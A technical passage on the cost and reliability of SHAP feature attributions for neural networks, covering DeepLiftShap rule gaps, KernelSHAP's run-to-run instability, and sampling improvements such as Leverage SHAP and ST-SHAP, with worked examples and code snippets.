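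A short background list removes this source of difficulty, since the average over 100 rows is easy to compute, but exact Shapley values can still be hard to compute. Deng and Papadimitriou proved in 1994 that they are hard even for weighted voting, where a coalition wins if its votes reach a quota. Two ordinary network units can reproduce such a vote with a single background row of zeros, so the same difficulty applies to neural networks.

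These results concern exact values in the worst case. They don't say that a particular trained network is hard to explain, and they leave approximation wide open. Suppose the output is a probability. Draw a random ordering of the features and a random background row, and record how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives. That change lies between −1 and 1, and its expected value is the Shapley value. By a standard bound on averages (Hoeffding's inequality), the mean of $m$ such draws is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

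$$m \ge \frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 2,952 draws, each taking two model evaluations, the error is at most 0.05 with 95% probability. This number of draws doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of features.

In a model with 220 features, many attributions may be around 0.005, too small to distinguish if the permitted error $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. Cutting $\varepsilon$ to a tenth multiplies the number of draws by a hundred. Approximation is always possible, but distinguishing the many small attributions of a wide model can take a lot of computation.

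### Ways to cut the cost, and their price

Batching is the first fix to try because it doesn't change the attributions beyond rounding. KernelExplainer passes all of an instance's artificial rows to the prediction function in one call, and the function should send them to the network in blocks of a few thousand, as the lender's wrapper does. Looping over single rows wastes most of a graphics card's capacity. LIME's image explainer sends only ten images at a time by default, but users can raise that number. Larger blocks use more memory on the graphics card, and blocks that are too large cause another crash.

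Grouping features can save far more. The lender's system has 41 features, so one explanation takes 213,000 evaluations with 100 background rows. If the whole account history counts as one feature, six are left. They have 62 coalitions besides the empty and the full one, few enough for KernelExplainer to use them all, and the job shrinks to 6,200 evaluations. The result is then exact for that background. A simple way to do this is to replace the 36 monthly columns with a single column that holds a row number, and let the wrapper look up the history:

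```python
history = HISTORIES[rows[:, 5].astype(int)]
```

The artificial rows now contain only 101 different histories, the applicant's own and those of the 100 background rows, so a wrapper that caches scores needs to run the slow network only 101 times. But the lender learns only how much the history mattered, not which month. The group's attribution also may not equal the sum of the 36 attributions it replaces. SHAP has had built-in grouping since version 0.36.0 (August 2020), through an explainer that works down a hierarchy of feature groups. It computes Owen values, which extend Shapley values to grouped features and can also differ from ordinary Shapley values.

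Using fewer background rows reduces the number of model evaluations proportionally. With ten rows instead of 100, the 50-feature example needs 21,480 evaluations. But changing the background changes the correct Shapley values. If the rows are a random sample meant to represent a larger population, a tenfold cut makes the sampling error about three times as large. Users may have used fewer rows without knowing it, because before version 0.52.0 SHAP did not log a message when it reduced the background data itself.

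A learned explainer does most of its computation during training. FastSHAP trains a second network to output attributions for the first in a single pass. ViaSHAP, by Alkhatib and colleagues, combines the explainer and the predictor in one model, which computes an attribution for each feature and then adds them up to get its prediction. Once trained, ViaSHAP explained 1,000 Indian Pines predictions in 0.0023 seconds, while KernelSHAP took twelve hours. Its best variant also predicted about as well as XGBoost and random forests across 25 datasets.

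ViaSHAP can't explain a model that is already in use, because it has to replace that model. It also needs gradient-based training, which rules out decision trees. It fills in absent features with fixed values. When Alkhatib and colleagues averaged over background data instead, the models didn't predict accurately.

Learned explainers are also least accurate on the wide datasets where KernelSHAP is slowest. Alkhatib and colleagues compared ViaSHAP and FastSHAP with converged KernelSHAP values, using $R^2$, where 1 is a perfect match. ViaSHAP scored 0.95 on Adult but only 0.33 on the wider Indian Pines dataset, while FastSHAP fell from 0.85 to −0.62. A negative value means that giving every feature the same average attribution would have been closer to the KernelSHAP values.

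## Can an explainer finish without an error and still return wrong attributions?

Yes. The easiest cases to catch are those in which the attributions don't add up. The additivity check tests whether

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i = f(x) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\bigl(b^{(k)}\bigr),$$

to within rounding error, where $x$ is the input under explanation and $b^{(1)}, \dots, b^{(K)}$ are the background rows. As the toy function showed, wrong attributions can still have the right sum. For the lender's model with 41 features, 40 attributions could take any values at all and the last one could still make the sum correct.

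### How DeepExplainer and DeepLiftShap work

DeepExplainer has a close relative in DeepLiftShap, which belongs to Captum, Meta's explanation library for PyTorch. Both run the network on the real input and on a background row, then work backwards from the output. The ordinary gradient is enough for a linear layer. For a nonlinear function $g$ it gives only the slope at the real input, so the explainers replace it with the average slope between the two runs:

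$$m = \frac{g(z) - g(z^{b})}{z - z^{b}}.$$

Here $z$ is the value that enters the function for the real input, and $z^b$ is the value for the background row. Chaining these slopes back to the inputs gives one multiplier per feature. Each feature's attribution is its multiplier times the difference between its real and background values, averaged over all background rows.

The function $f = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ applies a ReLU, a very common nonlinear layer, to $x_1 + x_2 - 1$. Between the background row (0, 0) and the input (1, 2), the value entering the ReLU rises from −1 to 2 and its output rises from 0 to 2, so the average slope is 2/3. Multiplying this slope by each feature's change gives attributions of 2/3 and 4/3, which add up to the output change of 2, as they should. The plain gradient at the input is 1, which would give attributions of 1 and 2. These add up to 3, which is 1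 more than the output change.

The exact Shapley values are 0.5 and 1.5, so DeepExplainer's rule passes the additivity check in this example but gives only approximate attributions.

The software also has to identify which layers are nonlinear. Captum keeps a list of twelve nonlinear layer types, including ReLU, sigmoid and max pooling. Traditionally, any layer not on the list got the plain gradient, as if it were linear. This is correct for linear layers but would be wrong for an unlisted activation function. The unrecognised layer in the warning reported to SHAP, for example, was named Chomp1d. A layer of that name normally just cuts surplus time steps off the end of a sequence, and the plain gradient is correct for that operation.

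### A DNA motif that wasn't there

tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, a tutorial for a genomics library, demonstrates the problem on a network named BPNet. The network takes a sequence of 2,114 DNA letters and predicts the binding of a protein, in this case GATA2. One output predicts the strength of the overall binding signal. The other, the profile, predicts how the signal is distributed over 1,000 positions.

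The tutorial places AGATAAG, a motif that GATA2 binds strongly, in the middle of a random sequence. It uses twenty shuffled copies of the sequence as the background. For the overall signal, tangermeme and Captum gave the same attributions, with gaps of about $10^{-7}$.

The profile needs an extra layer because the explainer can explain only one number at a time. This layer converts the 1,000 raw scores into probabilities with a softmax function, multiplies each score by its probability and adds up the products. Because the layer is custom, it was not on either library's list. tangermeme finished the run but warned that the gaps were too high, ranging from 0.66 to 1.40 across the 20 background sequences.

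The first attempt to register the layer as nonlinear crashed because the rule requires as many outputs as inputs, and this layer turns 1,000 numbers into one. Splitting the layer in two fixed this. The first part does the softmax and the multiplication and returns 1,000 numbers, and the second part adds them up. Only the first part needs registering, because addition is linear. The gaps then fell to around $10^{-7}$.

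Both the uncorrected and the corrected attributions highlighted AGATAAG, although the corrected values were much lower. The tutorial then repeated the test with GATAA, a weaker version of the motif. The uncorrected attributions highlighted it too, with gaps of 0.61 to 1.06, but the motif disappeared from the corrected ones. The network's predictions support the correction, because the predicted profile had clear peaks around the strong motif and at most a slight bump around the weak one. A biologist relying on the uncorrected attributions could have concluded that the network predicts much stronger binding at GATAA than it does.

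tangermeme tested only one network and compared the motifs by eye, so the demonstration can't tell us how often a wrong attribution would mislead a biologist. But it does show that a plausible picture is poor evidence of correct attributions. Most of the network's layers had the right rules, so the attributions still highlighted a recognisable motif.

Captum returned the same wrong attributions with no warning about the gap. The only way the tutorial found to register the layer was to change a dictionary inside Captum's code:

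```python
import captum.attr._core.deep_lift as deep_lift

deep_lift.SUPPORTED_NON_LINEAR[MyLayer] = deep_lift.nonlinear
```

`MyLayer` stands for the user's own layer class, which must again return as many numbers as it receives.

### Does current Captum still behave this way?

Captum's code from June 2026 still gives no warning when the gap is large, but it now has rules for many individual operations inside a custom layer, such as exponentials, squares, softmax and the product of two varying quantities. For products, the rule divides the joint effect equally between the two factors. On the earlier toy function, $x_1 x_2 + x_3$, the plain gradient gives 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 3 instead of 2. The new rule gives the correct 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

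The extra BPNet layer consists of a softmax, a product and a sum, so current Captum should handle it without registration, but older installations won't. Even version 0.9.0, dated 17 April 2026 in piwheels' *captum*, may lack the new rules. Users can check by searching their copy of `deep_lift.py` for `_DeepLiftTensorOpMode`.

Some nonlinear operations still have no rule, including logarithms, absolute values, the SiLU activation function and layer normalisation, a standard component of transformers. Captum's *DeepLift* documentation also warns that the library can't access the nonlinear steps inside PyTorch's built-in recurrent layers. The lender's history network would have this problem if it used a built-in LSTM. The documentation suggests building a custom recurrent layer instead.

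Captum returns the gap, which it calls the convergence delta, only if the user sets `return_convergence_delta=True`. A large gap can be a false alarm. Genomics users often apply a correction for the fact that each position holds exactly one DNA letter, and Captum computes the gap after this correction, when the attributions no longer have to add up. In the tutorial, this produced gaps of 2.3 to 3.8 for the overall binding signal, even though the underlying attributions were correct.

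Rounding also produces gaps. In tangermeme's measurements, they were up to about $10^{-4}$ on a graphics card, compared with $10^{-7}$ on an ordinary processor. With 64-bit numbers, both fell to around $10^{-16}$. The tutorial's rough guide is that gaps above 0.01 come from a missing rule and gaps below 0.001 come from rounding.

These thresholds depend on the scale of the output. If a fraud model's probabilities are all around 0.005, its attributions could be completely wrong with a gap below 0.01. A gap above 0.01 can also be small relative to the output difference the attributions have to explain. Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* reports gaps of up to 0.029 for a tiny network whose only nonlinear layer is a supported ReLU, which is less than 1% of that difference. It therefore makes sense to compare the gap with the output difference. It also helps to repeat a few explanations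 with 64-bit numbers, because this will shrink a gap caused by rounding but not one caused by a missing rule.

### Additivity errors in DeepExplainer

DeepExplainer runs the additivity check by default and stops with an error if the gap is too large. In April 2024 a user reported to the SHAP project that DeepExplainer's attributions for a TensorFlow model didn't add up to the model's output. The problem also occurs outside SHAP and Captum. In April 2020 a user of the DeepExplain library asked on GitHub why its DeepLIFT attributions didn't match the output difference.

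Users can turn the check off with `check_additivity=False`. The developers of one project did this in their tests for skorch, a library that gives PyTorch networks a scikit-learn interface, and noted on GitHub that the attributions might then be inaccurate.

The setting doesn't change the attributions. It only removes the comparison, so a failed run becomes a silent failure. Turning the check off is reasonable if the gap is just rounding, but the user should measure it first. For a network with one output, two lines are enough:

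```python
values = explainer.shap_values(X, check_additivity=False)
gap = predict(X) - predict.mean() - values.reshape(len(X), -1).sum(axis=1)
```

Here `predict` returns one number per row. If the gap is large, explaining the output of successively deeper layers can locate the fault, because the gap first appears at the layer that lacks a correct rule.

The check can't detect mistakes that affect both sides of the equation. If the lender's wrapper scrambled the account histories, the attributions would still add up, because the check would compare them with the output of the same faulty function.

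### Why KernelSHAP passes however poor its estimates are

Since KernelSHAP's regression is constrained to give the correct sum, the additivity check tells us nothing about how well it estimated the individual values.

Suppose a model computes $f = x_1 x_2$ and ignores a third feature, $x_3$. For the input (1, 1, 1) and the background row (0, 0, 0), the exact Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If the regression uses only two coalitions, one with just $x_1$ present and one with just $x_2$, the model outputs 0 for both, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ get attributions of 0. The attributions must add up to 1, so the irrelevant $x_3$ gets an attribution of 1. The regression still fits both coalitions perfectly, and the additivity gap is zero.

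With three features, KernelExplainer would use all six intermediate coalitions and get the right answer. For the lender's 41 features, it uses 2,130 of about 2.2 trillion coalitions by default. The error will usually be much smaller than in the example, but the check can't detect it, however large it is.

PermutationExplainer passes automatically too, because the changes along any ordering of the features add up to the total change. In the order 1, 2, 3, the contributions are 0, 1 and 0. These are wrong for $x_1$ and $x_2$, but their sum is correct. But PermutationExplainer always gives $x_3$ exactly zero, since adding an irrelevant feature never changes the output of a deterministic model.

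### Pixels that can't affect the output

An irrelevant feature is a better test than the sum, because we know its correct attribution is zero. In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits in 784-pixel images. The networks' units send each other all-or-nothing pulses, and each network's weights are limited to either 0 and 1 or −1, 0 and 1. Many pixels had zero weight to every unit in the hidden layer, so they couldn't affect the output.

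Kar and colleagues counted a pixel as relevant if the absolute value of its SHAP attribution exceeded a fixed threshold. They then worked out what share of these pixels had no connection to the hidden layer:

| Samples | Share of "relevant" pixels without a connection | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 57.45% | 4.7 seconds |
| 100,000 | 46.34% | 38.3 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 36.95% | 173.6 seconds |

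The three shares average 47%. The exact Shapley value of an unconnected pixel is zero when SHAP fills in absent features from background data independently of the present ones, so the false positives come from errors in estimating Shapley values rather than from their definition.

Kar and colleagues name the SHAP library but not the explainer they used. They describe a method that samples inputs without looking inside the network, which fits KernelExplainer but isn't specific enough to confirm it. They also don't report the background data or the threshold. The 47% is therefore hard to interpret, because noisy estimates and a low threshold both produce false positives.

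The fall from 57% to 37% suggests that sampling error causes at least part of the problem. Using a hundred times as many samples should make random errors about ten times smaller. If the threshold had been well above the remaining noise, the share would have fallen close to zero, so the threshold was probably too low even for a million samples. A higher threshold would have removed more unconnected pixels, but also some connected pixels with small effects. The average depends on the three sample sizes, and a fourth run with ten million samples would probably have lowered it.

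Random input encoding may be another source of noise. Six of the twelve networks in the study convert each pixel into random pulses. If the prediction function draws new pulses at every call, the output changes even when the image doesn't, so any sampling method can give an unconnected pixel a non-zero attribution. Kar and colleagues don't specify which networks they used for the SHAP comparison.

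The study shows that SHAP can assign importance to features that have no effect, but it can't give a general error rate for SHAP. Kar and colleagues' own logic-based method never includes unconnected pixels. Its faster version took between three minutes and an hour per explanation, depending on the network.

Practitioners can run a similar test on any model by adding columns that the prediction function ignores. The lender could append five columns of random numbers to both the background data and the applicants, then drop them before calling the model:

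```python
def with_dummies(rows):
    return predict_default(rows[:, :41])
```

The correct attributions for the five extra columns are zero, so the values KernelExplainer gives them indicate the size of the noise. Real features with attributions of similar size can't be distinguished from irrelevant ones. The test needs `l1_reg=0` because the default feature selection could set the extra columns' attributions to zero and hide the noise.

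### Correct attributions for the wrong output

An explainer can also calculate everything correctly for an output that the user didn't mean to explain.

Classifiers often compute log-odds first and convert them to probabilities at the end. Suppose a short credit history raises one applicant's log-odds of default from 0 to 1, which raises the probability from 50% to 73%. A missed payment raises another applicant's log-odds from 4 to 6, but the probability rises only from 98.2% to 99.8%. The missed payment counts twice as much as the short history in log-odds, but only about a fifteenth as much in probability. Averaging attributions over many applicants can therefore rank features differently on each scale.

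Attributions can legitimately be computed in either log-odds or probabilities. Log-odds attributions measure how much a feature changed the model's score, while probability attributions measure how much it changed the final prediction. In a network with several classes, softmax makes the probabilities add up to 1, so a feature can raise the probability of one class just by lowering the score of another. Attributions for the first class's raw score leave out that effect.

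Adding up the attributions can show that they are being compared with the wrong scale. A difference between two probabilities always lies between −1 and 1, so attributions that add up to 3 can't be on the probability scale.

Choosing the wrong class is harder to notice. In a two-class model, the probabilities add up to 1, so the exact attributions for "repays" are those for "defaults" with the signs reversed. If a user mistook the first for the second, a high income would appear to increase the risk of default. A bar chart of average absolute values would look the same because it ignores the signs, and the additivity check would pass if it used the same wrong class. Python lists count from zero and scikit-learn sorts class names alphabetically, so "defaults" would be class 0 and "repays" class 1. The user should check this order before choosing a class.

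Averaging attributions from DeepExplainer's `ranked_outputs` option can mix classes even when the class numbers are correct. With `ranked_outputs=1`, SHAP explains the top-scoring class for each row, which can be "cat" for one photo and "dog" for the next, and returns the class numbers in a separate array. A user who doesn't check that array before averaging may combine explanations of different classes.

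The network may also be in training mode when the explainer calls it. PyTorch networks start in this mode, and the user has to switch them to prediction mode with `model.eval()`. Otherwise, dropout can make the outputs differ even between identical rows. DeepExplainer's additivity check may catch this, but KernelSHAP's regression spreads the noise over the features and still returns attributions with the required sum.

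Batch normalisation, which rescales values inside a network, causes another problem in training mode. It uses the average and spread of the current batch, so an applicant's prediction depends on which artificial rows the explainer sends in the same batch. By default, PyTorch also updates the layer's stored averages during each call, so running the explainer changes the model's later predictions. Before running the explainer, the user can pass the same rows through the network twice, once in a single batch and once in several smaller ones. The outputs should match to within rounding if the network is in prediction mode.

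## Why does KernelSHAP change its answer when it is run again or the network is retrained?

KernelSHAP estimates attributions from a random sample of coalitions, and users usually pick the background rows at random too. A second run uses different samples, so it can return different attributions for the same network and input. Retraining can also change the attributions, because random starting weights and random data order normally make each training run produce a slightly different function.

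A new sample of coalitions changes KernelSHAP's estimate but not the true Shapley values. This sampling noise disappears if the budget covers every coalition. SHAP's default budget does so for models with up to 11 features, which have at most 2,046 coalitions besides the empty and full ones.

Drawing new background rows changes even the exact Shapley values. But if the rows are meant to represent the whole training set, this change is sampling error, which shrinks as the number of rows grows.

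Retraining changes the model itself, so the old and new networks can have different exact Shapley values. More sampling would not remove that difference.

Repeated runs can separate these sources of variation. If the network and background rows stay fixed, any change between runs must come from the sampling of coalitions. Redrawing the background rows shows how much variation they add, and retraining the network shows how much training adds.

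### How noise reorders features

The standard error is the typical size of an estimate's random error. For an average of $n$ independent draws, it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. KernelSHAP fits a regression instead of taking a simple average, but Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, found that its error shrinks at the same rate in practice. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many coalitions.

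Suppose the true attributions are 0.050 for income and 0.045 for age, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.01. The difference between the two estimates then has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.01^2 + 0.01^2} = 0.0141$. KernelSHAP ranks age above income whenever the error in the difference outweighs the true gap of 0.005. If the errors follow a normal distribution, with $\Phi$ for its cumulative probability, this happens with probability

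$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.005}{0.0141}\right) = \Phi(-0.354) \approx 0.36.$$

A single run gives the wrong order 36% of the time, and two runs give different orders 46% of the time. For a single run to be wrong only 5% of the time, the gap must be 1.645 times the standard error of the difference, so each estimate's standard error must fall from 0.01 to 0.00215. This 4.65-fold reduction takes $4.65^2 \approx 22$ times as many samples. For a model with 20 features and 100 background rows, one explanation would need about 4.6 million model evaluations instead of 208,800.

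Extra coalitions reduce only the noise that comes from coalitions. With $C$ coalitions and $K$ background rows, the variance of an attribution (the square of its standard error) is roughly

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi_i) \approx \frac{a_i}{C} + \frac{b_i}{K},$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ depend on the model and the input. If the two terms are equal in the example, even an unlimited number of coalitions leaves a standard error of 0.0071, and the order is still wrong 31% of the time.

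### Five runs on the same predictions

Hwang and colleagues measured how often this reordering happens. On each of four tabular datasets, they trained five types of model: a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost, a plain neural network, and an FT-Transformer, which applies the attention mechanism of language models to the columns of a table. They explained each test case five times, with 100 background rows per run. They used separate seeds for training the model and choosing the background rows, so they could change either while keeping the other fixed.

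Comparing five runs in pairs gives ten comparisons per test case, or 90,000 across the 9,000 test cases from Give Me Some Credit, a dataset for predicting serious payment trouble. The table shows the results for KernelSHAP on the FT-Transformer, with the trained network fixed and the background rows drawn at random.

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Run pairs above the top-3 baseline | Run pairs with different leading features |
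|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | – |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

The top-3 measure is the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the number of features in both top-three lists to the number in at least one. Two identical lists have a distance of 0. If the lists share two features, four different features appear in total and the distance is $1 - 2/4 = 0.5$. The order of features within each list does not affect the distance.

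Hwang and colleagues used a simulation to set the baseline. They started from one ranking of the features and made two randomly disturbed copies. Each pair of features ordered differently than in the original ranking made a copy less likely, by a factor they varied between 0.3 and 0.5. They used the smallest average distance between such copies as the threshold.

The percentages described as "above the random baseline" are the share of run pairs whose top-three lists had different members. For German Credit, the threshold is 0.298, but the smallest possible distance between two different top-three lists is 0.5, so any change of membership exceeds the baseline. The percentages don't mean that half the rankings on Give Me Some Credit were as bad as random ones.

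The results for the leading feature can be interpreted without a baseline, and they separate the datasets more clearly. On German Credit and Diabetes, the feature with the largest average attribution ranked first in about 96–97% of individual runs, so most of the changes happened lower in the list. On Give Me Some Credit, it ranked first in only 70.2% of runs, and the leading feature was not the same in all five runs for 67.7% of the test cases. A lender who reports "the main reason" for each decision would often report a different one after a second run.

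Hwang and colleagues also compared whole rankings with rank-biased overlap, a measure that gives more weight to agreement near the top. On Give Me Some Credit, 23% to 42% of run pairs exceeded the baseline for the decision tree and the two neural networks. PermutationExplainer showed similar patterns to KernelSHAP, so switching to it doesn't fix the instability.

### Which draw caused the changes?

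The seed meant to control KernelSHAP's coalitions didn't work when the program sampled them, so Hwang and colleagues warn against attributing all of the variation between runs to the background rows.

The warning matters most for German Credit, whose 16 features have 65,536 coalitions, far more than the budget of 1,024. The other three datasets have at most ten features, so the budget covered all of their coalitions, and the background rows are the obvious cause of the changes there.

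A further experiment supports this reading. When Hwang and colleagues used all 313 training rows of Diabetes as the background, every run had the same background and the disagreement rounded to zero. On German Credit, about 9–13% of the top-three lists for the two neural networks still differed with the full background. The coalitions probably caused these differences, since the background no longer changed.

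Sampling coalitions makes KernelSHAP's results less stable when the data has many features. Hwang and colleagues ran KernelSHAP on a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features, using 1,024 coalitions and SHAP's selection of ten features. For the two types of neural network, the leading feature differed in 34–38% of run pairs and the top-three lists in 78–84%. Two runs shared only about five of their ten selected features. Many of the changes in the top three happened because one run's selection had left out a feature. Setting `l1_reg=0` prevents these omissions, but 1,024 coalitions are still a small sample for 278 features.

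### Why the distances looked small

On all four datasets, the Euclidean distance between two runs' attributions (the square root of the summed squared differences) almost never exceeded its own baseline at 100 background rows. A developer who checked only this distance would have concluded that the explanations were stable.

Part of the reason is that a small change can reorder two features with similar attributions. If income's attribution falls from 0.050 to 0.045 and age's rises from 0.045 to 0.050, the features swap ranks, but the Euclidean distance between the old and new attributions is only 0.007. Hwang and colleagues found that average attributions on Give Me Some Credit were small, which is consistent with this, although they didn't measure the gaps between neighbouring features in individual cases.

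The baseline for the distance was also lenient. It assumes that two runs divide a total attribution of 0.4 among the features at random, with most of it going to a few leading ones. For ten features, the threshold is at least 0.125, almost 18 times the distance caused by the swap, so an explainer could swap its two leading features in every run and stay far below the threshold.

The right measure depends on the purpose. A change in income's attribution from 0.050 to 0.045 is harmless if a developer only wants to know whether income accounts for about five percentage points of a prediction. But if a bank has to list the three main reasons for a rejection, the same change can alter which reasons appear in its letter.

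### Confident predictions can have unstable explanations

Hwang and colleagues compared confident predictions (probabilities below 0.1 or above 0.9) with uncertain ones (between 0.4 and 0.6). Explanations of the uncertain predictions generally varied more. But on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, feature rankings were less stable for the confident predictions with several types of model.

Only 6.7% of the borrowers in that dataset got into serious trouble. If the average prediction is 7% and a borrower's prediction is 3%, the model is confident, but the ten attributions have to add up to −0.04. When the total is this small, the attributions can easily lie close together.

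A confident prediction far from the average can be unstable too. The rejected loan applicant from the start of this report is a case from German Credit, to whom the FT-Transformer gave a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk. These are the results of the five runs:

| Feature | Median attribution | Range | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 |
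| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 | 3 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Existing credit lines | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 |

No feature made the top three in more than three of the five runs. This applicant is an extreme case, though. For the median applicant, three features were in the top three in at least four runs. Most applicants would get a fairly consistent explanation, but a single run isn't enough to identify the exceptions.

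### Getting more out of each coalition

Covert and Lee's most effective improvement is paired sampling. Whenever KernelSHAP draws a coalition, it also uses the complement, which contains the features the coalition left out. Each feature is then present in exactly half of the sampled coalitions, so none appears more often than another by chance.

They compared how many samples each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Without pairing, KernelSHAP needed 12.7 times as many samples on census data, 7.4 times on bank marketing data, 13.7 times on German Credit and 2.5 times on breast cancer data, or about nine times on average. Their models were boosted trees and logistic regressions, so the gain from pairing may differ on a neural network.

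Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, note that the SHAP library already pairs its coalitions and, where the budget allows, uses every coalition of a given size instead of sampling from them. A lack of pairing therefore can't explain the instability that Hwang and colleagues measured.

Musco and Witter change which coalitions KernelSHAP draws. The Shapley kernel favours very small and very large coalitions, so with 20 features about 30% of draws have one feature present or one absent. Musco and Witter start from leverage scores, which measure how much each row of a regression can influence the result. They proved that a coalition's leverage score is

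$$\ell(S) = \binom{n}{|S|}^{-1},$$

with $n$ features. All coalitions of one size together have a total score of 1, so every size should be equally likely. The method, Leverage SHAP, picks a size at random and then a coalition of that size. With 20 features, only about 11% of draws now have one feature present or one absent. New weights in the regression correct for the change, so the target is still the ordinary Shapley values.

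The number of coalitions Leverage SHAP needs to guarantee a given regression fit grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The error in the attributions depends on both that fit and how far the model is from a sum of separate feature effects.

Musco and Witter tested the method on eight datasets with XGBoost models, because TreeExplainer can compute the exact values needed for comparison. With ten coalitions per feature, its average squared error was 29% lower than the SHAP library's on the health survey NHANES and 92% lower on California house prices. The overall reduction was about 50%.

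Halving the squared error has the same effect as doubling the number of samples. In the ranking example, it would lower the chance of a wrong order from 36% to 31% if all the noise came from coalitions. This would save useful computation on a large job, but it isn't enough to reliably rank two features this close together.

### Measuring the remaining noise

KernelSHAP's output doesn't include an estimate of how uncertain its attributions are. Covert and Lee get one with little extra computation by splitting the coalitions into batches and running the regression on each batch. If each batch has $m$ coalitions and there are $n$ in total, the variance of the final estimate is about $m/n$ times the variance between the batch estimates.

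Suppose a feature's attribution has a standard deviation of 0.03 across ten batches of 200 coalitions. The estimate from all 2,000 coalitions then has a standard error of $0.03/\sqrt{10} = 0.0095$, and its 95% confidence interval extends about 0.019 in each direction. Two features whose attributions differ by 0.005 are too close to rank.

The program can use the same figures to determine when to stop. Covert and Lee suggest continuing until the largest standard error is below a small fraction (such as 1%) of the gap between the highest and lowest attributions. If that gap is 0.2 and the largest standard error is 0.0095, the target is 0.002 and the run is forecast to need 45,000 coalitions. In their tests, such forecasts were somewhat too high early in the run and became more accurate as it continued.

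These intervals leave out the background noise, because every batch uses the same rows. A simple loop that changes the background as well covers both:

```python
runs = []
for seed in range(10):
    background = shap.sample(X_train, 100, random_state=seed)
    explainer = shap.KernelExplainer(predict, background)
    runs.append(explainer.shap_values(applicant, l1_reg=0))

runs = np.stack(runs)
estimate = runs.mean(axis=0)
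std_error = runs.std(axis=0, ddof=1) / np.sqrt(len(runs))
```

The `random_state` argument is essential because without it `shap.sample` uses the same seed every time and returns the same rows, which hides the variation caused by the choice of background data.

The ten runs take ten times as much computation as one, but all of it contributes to the averaged result. Shapley values are averages over the background rows, so the mean of ten exact results with 100 rows each equals the exact result for all 1,000 rows. Averaging also reduces the coalition noise. Covert and Lee found that KernelSHAP's error is almost entirely random variation, with very little systematic bias, which averaging would not remove.

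### Removing the randomness from the coalitions

In *Shaping Up SHAP*, Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023) try to make KernelSHAP give the same answer on every run. They sort the coalitions into layers. Layer 1 contains those with one feature present or one absent, layer 2 those with two present or two absent, and so on. With 15 features and a budget of 1,200 coalitions, KernelSHAP uses all 30 coalitions in layer 1 and all 210 in layer 2. It then draws the remaining 960 at random from all the higher layers.

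ST-SHAP, a version of KernelSHAP, uses all 910 coalitions in layer 3 and draws only the last 50 at random, from layer 4. With a budget of exactly 30, 240 or 1,150 coalitions, it draws none at random.

Kelodjou and colleagues ran KernelSHAP 20 times on one case from a dried-bean dataset, with 200 coalitions and four features per explanation. They divided the number of features that appeared in every run by the number that appeared in any run, and got 0.74. ST-SHAP selected the same features in every run, for a score of 1.0, whenever the number of coalitions was enough to fill complete layers.

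ST-SHAP can give the same attributions on every run and still be wrong. Suppose a model computes $x_1 x_2 x_3$ and does not use $x_4$, the input is (1, 1, 1, 1), and the background row is all zeros. The exact Shapley values are 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0. With layer 1 alone, ST-SHAP averages each feature's effect when it is added first and when it is added last, which gives 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. These add up to 1.5 instead of 1, so the method subtracts a quarter of the excess from each, leaving 0.375, 0.375, 0.375 and −0.125. These attributions pass the additivity check and never change, but $x_4$ should have an attribution of 0 because the model does not use it.

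Kelodjou and colleagues compared layer 1's attributions with exact values on real data and found that their accuracy varied widely. For plain neural networks, the average $R^2$ was 0.99 on Boston house prices but only 0.41 on the census dataset Adult. For random forests on credit card data, it was 0.02, hardly better than giving every feature the same attribution. Adding layers normally helps, but each layer is much larger than the last. With 57 features, filling the first three takes nearly 62,000 coalitions.

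Fixing the random seed has the same weakness. It makes a result reproducible, which is useful for an audit, but it preserves whatever error that random sample had.

### How many background rows are enough?

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, tested the effect of the background alone by using DeepExplainer, which doesn't sample coalitions. They trained a small neural network to predict deaths in intensive care from the records of 31,442 admissions and explained its predictions for another 13,476. For each background size, they drew 100 different backgrounds and compared the results.

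Increasing the number of rows from 100 to 1,000 reduced the variance of the attributions by a factor of about 13 for the median variable, with a range from 5 for heart rate to 23 for sodium. Sampling theory predicts a factor of ten, so the results are roughly as expected.

The rankings improved less. Yuan and colleagues ranked the variables by their total attributions over all patients and scored how often the same variables were next to each other, with 1 for identical rankings. The score rose from 0.43 to 0.64. Even with 1,000 rows and more than 13,000 patients, the exact order remained uncertain. Variables in the middle of the ranking changed places more than those at the top and bottom.

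Hwang and colleagues found a similar limit for individual predictions. For the FT-Transformer on the Give Me Some Credit loan records, 49% of top-three feature lists differed with 100 background rows and 19% with 1,600. Using 1,600 rows instead of 100 would lengthen their 24-hour run on these records to about 16 days.

### Choosing the rows more carefully

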